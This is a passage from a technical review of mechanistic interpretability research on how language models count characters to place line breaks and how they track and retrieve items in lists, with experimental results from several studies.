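If this account is right, a false line start should also cause errors. Some of the heads that measure line width normally attend from one newline to the previous one. In git diffs, which list changes to code, they instead attend to the marker "@@", which can precede a new stretch of code.

When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths, these heads divided their attention between the newline and the marker, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. For example, a head that measured a 49-character line from a marker 20 characters into it would get a width of only 29. The insertion also led the model astray when it was asked directly which of two lines was shorter.

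They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the newline's probability moderately from its original 0.79 and left the newline as the top prediction, but a few, mostly code symbols and delimiters such as ">>", lowered it a great deal. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newlines also tended to lower the probability more.

This correlation supports the proposed mechanism, but code symbols could also shift the model's predictions toward a different kind of text, with other rules for line breaks. Inserting "@@" while keeping the affected heads' attention fixed on the newline would distinguish between the two explanations.

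### Line breaks in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so other researchers have looked for the same curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction contained a newline where one belonged. It then used linear probes to test how well the count could be read from each layer. The last column shows how much of the variance among the average vectors lies in three directions.

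| Model | Newlines predicted | Best probe R² | Variance in three directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 94% |

Pythia-410m far outperforms the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, so size does not explain the differences. T-Tech suggests that training data matters more. The two Pythia models have almost the same probe scores, but the larger one predicts nearly twice as many of the newlines, which shows that having a count a probe can read is not enough to predict newlines well.

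In the stronger models, the averages trace a helix that turns about once every 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. The models may not use this period, because principal component analysis of a smooth curve often produces slow waves that fit whatever range was sampled. T-Tech would need to repeat the measurement at other line widths to tell.

T-Tech ran no interventions, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They also found a helix, and removing the three directions it spans at layer 5 sharply increased the model's error in placing line breaks. Removing three random directions had little or no effect.

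Training the model toward a cleaner helix made its line breaks more accurate. Before any further training, they missed the target width by 13.5 characters on average. Training a small set of added weights only to bring the layer-5 vectors closer to an ideal helix, and not on the model's predictions, reduced this error to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the newlines reduced it to 4.6.

However, copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the training must also have improved something else. The helix directions are necessary for accurate line breaks in this model, but imprecision in them does not account for most of its errors.

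A model may also learn the curve as it learns to predict line breaks. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer on synthetic text with one fixed line width. The curve appeared rapidly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count directions had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve formed.

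### The same comparison in other tasks

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the prompt asks for a sentence of ten words, three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the request. Each head is most active at a different stage of the sentence, and their combined output is largest just before the end.

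Given two random strings of equal length, the model can also infer that length and predict that a third string will end after about the same number of characters. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters. They replaced the activations at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with activations from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters, and the model then usually ended the third string near the shorter length. The closing delimiter therefore stores the target length, as a newline stores the line width in Haiku.

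In the three heads, the keys for different target lengths lie on a curve, and so do the queries for different positions in the string. The two curves line up so that a query matches the key best when the string has reached its target length. This alignment resembles that in Haiku's boundary heads, but the evidence for it comes from comparing activations, not from changing them.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

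In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether other ordered quantities form similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives the range across the three models. Probe scores are accuracies, except for numeric magnitude (the number's power of ten), which is scored by R².

| Quantity | Best probe score | Directions for 90% of variance |
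|---|---:|---:|
| Bracket depth | 0.53–0.57 | 1 |
| Table column | 0.98–1.00 | 1 |
| Indentation level | 0.94–0.95 | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0.75–0.82 | 1–4 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table column have the simple structure, that indentation and table row need more dimensions, and that magnitude has no orderly curve. They suggest that the first two are simple because the model can compute them from the token itself. This explanation is doubtful for bracket depth, since the same closing bracket can occur at any depth.

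The bracket result is also weaker evidence for a counting curve than it appears in the table. In Gemma-2-2B, the average vector for depth 0 differs from the others, and the vectors for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. A model that recorded only whether any bracket was open would show much the same pattern. The probe also reached at least 99% accuracy on its training data but only 53–57% on new data.

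The study looked for heads that transform these quantities by measuring how much each head's query matrix changes the distances between the average vectors. Qwen scored much higher than the Gemma models for indentation (0.80 against 0.21 and 0.33), and its high-scoring heads kept the indentation levels in order. But this measure would miss a head that only rotated one count to match another, because rotation doesn't change distances. It also ignores the keys, which a boundary head needs for the comparison.

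Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's values along the three main directions with those of a token from a different class. For the four quantities other than magnitude, probe accuracy fell by 0.26 to 0.83, while changing values along random directions lowered it by at most 0.01. The three directions therefore hold most of what the probe uses, but the experiment did not measure the model's predictions. A test comparable to the one in Haiku would change the indentation level represented inside the model and check how many spaces the model writes on the next line.

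## How models track the order of items and use it for retrieval

To answer a question about a list, a model may need the item index, not a count of tokens or characters. For example:

> The apple is in box A, the pear is in box B, the key is in box C. What is in box B?

If each word and punctuation mark is one token, "pear" is at position 9 and has item index 2, because it belongs to the second group.

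Simple induction doesn't give the answer, because the token after the earlier "B" is a comma. A model could answer in three steps:

1. While reading the list, it adds one mark to the residual stream at "apple" and "A", another at "pear" and "B", and a third at "key" and "C".
2. At the "B" in the question, a head finds the earlier "B" and copies its mark.
3. At the end of the question, another head looks for the object with the same mark, attends to "pear" and copies it to the output.

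The position signal that GPT-2 uses to choose a name may work similarly, but the prompts used to study it could not separate an item index from other cues. Lists of boxes, people and foods allow more direct tests.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such marks in Pythia and LLaMA models and called them binding IDs. They proposed that the model simply adds the ID to the vector for the word:

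$$h_{\text{pear}}\approx f(\text{pear})+b_2$$

Here *f* represents the object and *b*₂ marks it as part of the second group. The box label "B" gets its own matching vector.

Their main experiments used LLaMA 30B and short texts that said two people lived in the capitals of two different countries. To isolate the IDs, they subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second and averaged the result over many texts, so that the countries themselves cancelled out. They then added this average difference to the activations at the first country and subtracted it from those at the second, which swapped the IDs without changing the words. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model named the right city.

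| IDs exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy near zero, rather than near one half, means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of IDs made them match again and restored the correct answers. Random vectors had almost no effect.

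In another experiment, Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the rotary positions of the two people. The answers hardly changed, even after the full swap. Moving the countries made the model slightly favour whichever country came later, regardless of who lived there. The model therefore relies on something already stored in the residual stream to pair people with countries when it answers, rather than on token positions.

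With only two items, these experiments cannot show that the IDs have an order, because two unordered labels would also keep the pairs apart. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that models solved in a different way, so the mechanism is not universal.

### A direction that encodes order

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven boxes and applied principal component analysis to its activations at the box labels. In the middle layers, such as layer 8, the activations lined up along one direction in the order in which the text mentioned the boxes, regardless of the letters on the labels.

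They then moved the first label's activation along this direction in equal steps. In one example with seven boxes, the first held coffee, the second a stone and the third a map. After one step the model answered "stone", and after two it answered "map". Over six steps, its answers came from boxes 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 and 7. The repeated and skipped boxes suggest that each index covers a range of values, and that these ranges differ in width. On average over several datasets, each object's logit peaked at roughly the expected number of steps. Dai and colleagues found similar directions in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

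In a regular list, token position rises with item index, so a direction that encodes one can look like it encodes the other. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues built prompts with filler words, which move an item to a later token position without changing its place in the list.

### The heads that carry the index

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) looked for the attention heads that use this information in the original LLaMA 7B. Its prompts also listed seven boxes, but put each object before its box's label so that the model could not just continue an earlier phrase.

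They used path patching to work backwards from the answer. For each prompt, they made a corrupted version with random objects, labels and question, and inserted its activations along one path at a time. Each path's score is (*p′* − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the normal probability of the correct object and *p′* is its probability after the patch. The paths with the most negative scores matter most.

Patching into the logits revealed heads that attend to the correct object and copy it. Patching into those heads' queries revealed a second group of heads that determines where they attend, and patching into the second group's values revealed the source of its information. One more step traced the information back to the list itself. The table follows the forward flow of information, so it reverses this order.

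| Heads | Number | Token where they act | What they affect |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The queried label's earlier mention | Values of the position detectors |
| Position detectors | 20 | The label in the question | Values of the position transmitters |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token | Queries of the value fetchers |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token | The logits |

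Some heads have more than one role. Head 23 of layer 11, for instance, is a structure reader, a position detector or a position transmitter, depending on the token.

The circuit answered 66% of prompts correctly, the same as the full model, when Prakash and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages. Random circuits of the same size scored zero. But the circuit leaves out some backup heads. When they removed the value fetchers, the full model still answered 19% of prompts correctly, while the rest of the circuit answered none correctly.

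To find out what each group carries, they patched its outputs from other prompts designed to give different answers. Applied to the running example, which asks about box B, the tests would look like this:

| Prompt that supplies the heads' outputs | What the heads would carry | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in box X, the cup is in box Y, the coin is in box Z. What is in box Z? | The object | coin |
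| The same list, followed by: What is in box A? | The label | apple |
| The same list, followed by: What is in box Z? | The place in the list | key |

The value fetchers mainly carried the object, and most of the position detectors and transmitters carried its position. None of the three tests gave a clear result for the structure readers, so their name is based only on their attention patterns, which stay mostly within their own part of the list.

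These prompts had a fixed layout, so "place" could still mean a token position. Prakash and colleagues report only early evidence that the model measures position relative to the list.

The model still relies largely on the same circuit after further training. Two versions given extra training on arithmetic answered 82% of the prompts correctly, and the original 72 heads alone reached 72–73% in those versions. When Prakash and colleagues copied the value fetchers' outputs from either version into the original model, the original performed as well as that version. The extra training therefore seems to have strengthened the existing mechanism, though it also added heads to the circuit.

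### Three ways to find an item

The positional account works well for short lists but poorly for the middle of long ones. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three routes:

- The positional route finds the group's place in the list and fetches the object there.
- The lexical route uses the name in the question, such as "box B", to find the object paired with that name.
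- The reflexive route uses a pointer to the object's own token, which an earlier step has already found.

The causal mask can make the reflexive route necessary. In the running example, "pear" comes before "B", so the residual stream at "pear" cannot contain the label, and a search for "B" finds no match there. The later token "B" can attend back to "pear" and store a pointer to it, which the question tokens can then copy.

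To separate the routes, the researchers paired prompts in which each route leads to a different object. A version with boxes would be:

> Original: Box A holds the apple, box B holds the pear, box C holds the key, box D holds the coin. What is in box D?
>
> Counterfactual: Box B holds the apple, box A holds the key, box C holds the pear, box D holds the coin. What is in box A?

The correct answers are "coin" and "key". The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the counterfactual prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and inserted it into the original run. The model should then answer "pear" if the inserted residual stream carries "second group", "apple" if it carries "box A", and "key" if it carries a pointer to "key".

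In the last case, the patch might instead have carried over the finished answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual answer to a word that was not in the original prompt. The model did not give this word when they patched at the same layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. The signal at the earlier layer must therefore have been a pointer, which had no target in the original prompt.

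In lists of 20 groups, the positional route determined Gemma 2 2B's answers almost alone for groups at the beginning and end of the list. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one it pointed to, so the positional signal was still present but less precise. The lexical route was strongest when the requested item came last in its group, and the reflexive route was strongest when that item came first.

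This pattern held in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine on two tasks, and two of the models on ten tasks.

They also fitted a formula for the score of the object in group *i*:

$$Y_i=w_P\,\mathcal N\!\left(i;\,i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_L(i_L)\,[i=i_L]+w_R(i_R)\,[i=i_R]$$

The positional route points to group *i_P*, the lexical route to *i_L* and the reflexive route to *i_R*. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive routes each add to the score of only one group. The positional route instead adds a bell curve, whose width σ is largest for groups in the middle. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

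The table shows how closely these probabilities matched those of Gemma 2 2B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The columns give the requested item's place within a group of three.

| Routes included | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional route | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical route | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive route | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
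| Positional route only, with bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional route only, with a single group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues contrast the combined score of 0.95 with an average of 0.44 for the earlier view that models use position alone. This comparison understates how well position alone does, because it treats the positional signal as always picking out exactly one group. A blurred positional signal scores 0.69 to 0.84 without the other routes. The 0.95 describes the fit to probabilities averaged over 150 patches for each combination of groups, so it does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

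The account also held when the researchers put unrelated sentences between the groups. With moderate amounts of filler, the balance between the routes stayed much the same. With 10,000 tokens, the lexical route weakened, and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

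### Counting facts, not names

More direct evidence that models count items comes from Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*. The experiments used lists of who eats what and measured the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Zhou calculated how this vector changes, on average, when the question switches from one fact to another. For a switch from the first fact to the second, the result is

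$$v=\mathbb E\,[\,h(\text{question about fact 2})-h(\text{question about fact 1})\,]$$

If the vector encodes order, it should have the same effect on a list with entirely different words. In the running example, adding it to a question about box A should make the model answer "pear".

Zhou tested all twelve switches between four facts on new lists. Vectors averaged from other lists produced the intended answer in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. The change measured on the new list itself produced the intended answer in over 90% of cases in each model. The index is therefore only part of what the question adds to the residual stream, especially in Llama.

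Tests using facts with two subjects show that the models track the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Ann and Ben eat the apple. Carl eats the pear", Carl is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases in each model, the vector for a question about Carl was closer to the typical vector for a second fact than to the one for a third fact. In Qwen, a switching vector chosen by the order of facts worked 65.3% of the time, while one chosen by the order of names never worked.

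Zhou added filler text to distinguish order from token distance. In Qwen, the vector selected the fact with the right index 72 percentage points more often than the fact at the original distance. The gap was smaller in Gemma and Llama.

The vectors for later facts also lie closer together. Edits reached a fact more reliably when its vector was further from its nearest neighbour, and this distance explained 82% of the variation within models. In Qwen, edits reached the first fact 82–95% of the time. The rate was lower towards the middle and usually rose slightly at the end. The crowding of later vectors could explain the blurred positional signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

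Models seem to learn the index early in training. Zhou compared questions about the same two people before and after reversing the order of their facts. In OLMo-2-7B, after 5 billion tokens of training, switching the question from one person to the other changed the vector in nearly the same direction for both orders (a cosine of 0.98), as expected if the model represents the name. By 42 billion tokens, the cosine was −0.61, so the change now depended on the order.

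### What happens after a swap

The contents of a list can change before the question appears. If the running example continues with "Swap the contents of box A and box B", box B now holds the apple. A model could update its record of both boxes immediately, or keep the original record and apply the swap when it answers.

Oh and Demberg found evidence for the second approach in Gemma and Llama models. Patching the residual stream just after the swap instruction had a weaker effect than patching it where the model was about to answer. Information about the object also came directly from its original mention, not through an updated record of the box.

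Path patches into the heads' values and queries revealed a circuit with five groups:

1. *Binding anchors* write information about a box at its place in the list.
2. *Swap position transmitters* read this information through their values and carry it through the swap instruction.
3. *Position updaters* use it in their queries, which directs their attention to the box that now matters.
4. *Dereferencers* read the result through their values.
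5. *Answer retrievers* use the dereferencers' output in their queries, attend to the object and copy it.

The Gemma-2-9B circuit described earlier reached an accuracy of 0.89 with 38 heads. It contains no binding anchors, perhaps because the residual stream already held the necessary information. In three other models, circuits of 40 to 83 heads scored between 0.71 and 0.91.

The dereferencers are the group of heads whose attention pattern selected a place in the list in the earlier patching experiment. To test how, Oh and Demberg estimated the binding IDs in these heads' queries and keys. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the ID in the query raised attention to the other box and its object, relative to the original pair, by a factor of about 14. Changing the IDs in the keys had a similar effect. Changing the query and the original pair's keys together, so that they matched again, removed the shift.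 This is what one would expect if the heads compare the IDs in the query and keys.

The evidence for this comparison is weaker in other models. In Gemma-3-12B the effects were small. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the query had no more effect than adding a random vector, while changing the keys still redirected attention. The label "position updater" is also less well supported than "dereferencer", because patching the position updater group's attention patterns had a weaker effect.

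### Heads that select a reported position

In some tasks, one or two heads largely determine which position a model reports. Zou, Sun and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, 2026) gave models ten labelled tokens and added a vector to the residual stream at one of them. The models had to report that token's label or say that nothing had changed. Three models averaged 44–66% accuracy on prompts with an added vector, compared with 10% for guessing among the labels.

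Zou and colleagues found two such *router heads* in Qwen3-4B, one in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Gemma-3-12B. These heads attend from the end of the prompt to the token just after the altered one. When they redirected this attention to the token after a different candidate, that candidate's label became the most common answer in all three models, although the effect was weaker in Gemma.

This is causal evidence that the heads select a place, but not that they use an item index. A head could find the altered token because its vector is unusual, and the model could then output whatever label the text gives that token. The models still did better than chance when the labels were in random order, which fits this explanation. The task also differs from retrieving an object from a box, so these heads may not be part of the circuits for entity tracking.

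### Selecting items by meaning

Other heads select items from a list without using their order. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studied questions such as which item in a list is a fruit. In Llama-70B, *filter heads* in the middle layers attend to the item that fits the description.

The head's query encodes the description of the item to find. The researchers took the queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list. The model chose the fruit in the new list about 86% of the time. The same heads worked almost as well for people's professions (84%), but not for finding a word that rhymes (4%).

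Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the queries before rotation, so the patch transferred their content without the positional rotation. The queries still contained a little information about order, and averaging them over prompts with the fruit at different places in the list made the patch slightly more effective.

Filter heads work this way when the question follows the list. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result at that item. Patching the filter heads' queries then has much less effect.

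### From token position to item index

None of these studies traces how a network turns token positions into an item index. Feng and Steinhardt examined the IDs after the model had formed them. Prakash and colleagues could not determine what the structure readers do, and Zhou edited the residual stream without tracing the heads that write to it. Gurnee and colleagues did identify the heads that produce the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

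In the running example, the causal mask means that "pear" must get its index from earlier text, before the model reads "B". One simple method would be to count commas. If a head divided its attention evenly between the BOS token and all earlier commas, BOS would get all the attention at "apple", half at "pear" and a third at "key". These values get closer together along the list, as do the vectors that Zhou measured.

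Counting punctuation cannot be the whole explanation. Zhou also placed the facts in short paragraphs among unrelated sentences, which have their own punctuation. The switching vectors still selected the intended fact in 44.5% of cases in Qwen, 42.4% in Gemma and 14.0% in Llama, so the models must have some way to tell which sentences count as items.

Two prompts could help identify the heads involved. Replacing "The apple is in box A," with "The sky is very clear today," keeps "pear" at position 9 but changes its item index from 2 to 1. Researchers could then patch early heads from one prompt into the other and measure which ones shift the representation of "pear" along the ordering direction that Dai and colleagues found.
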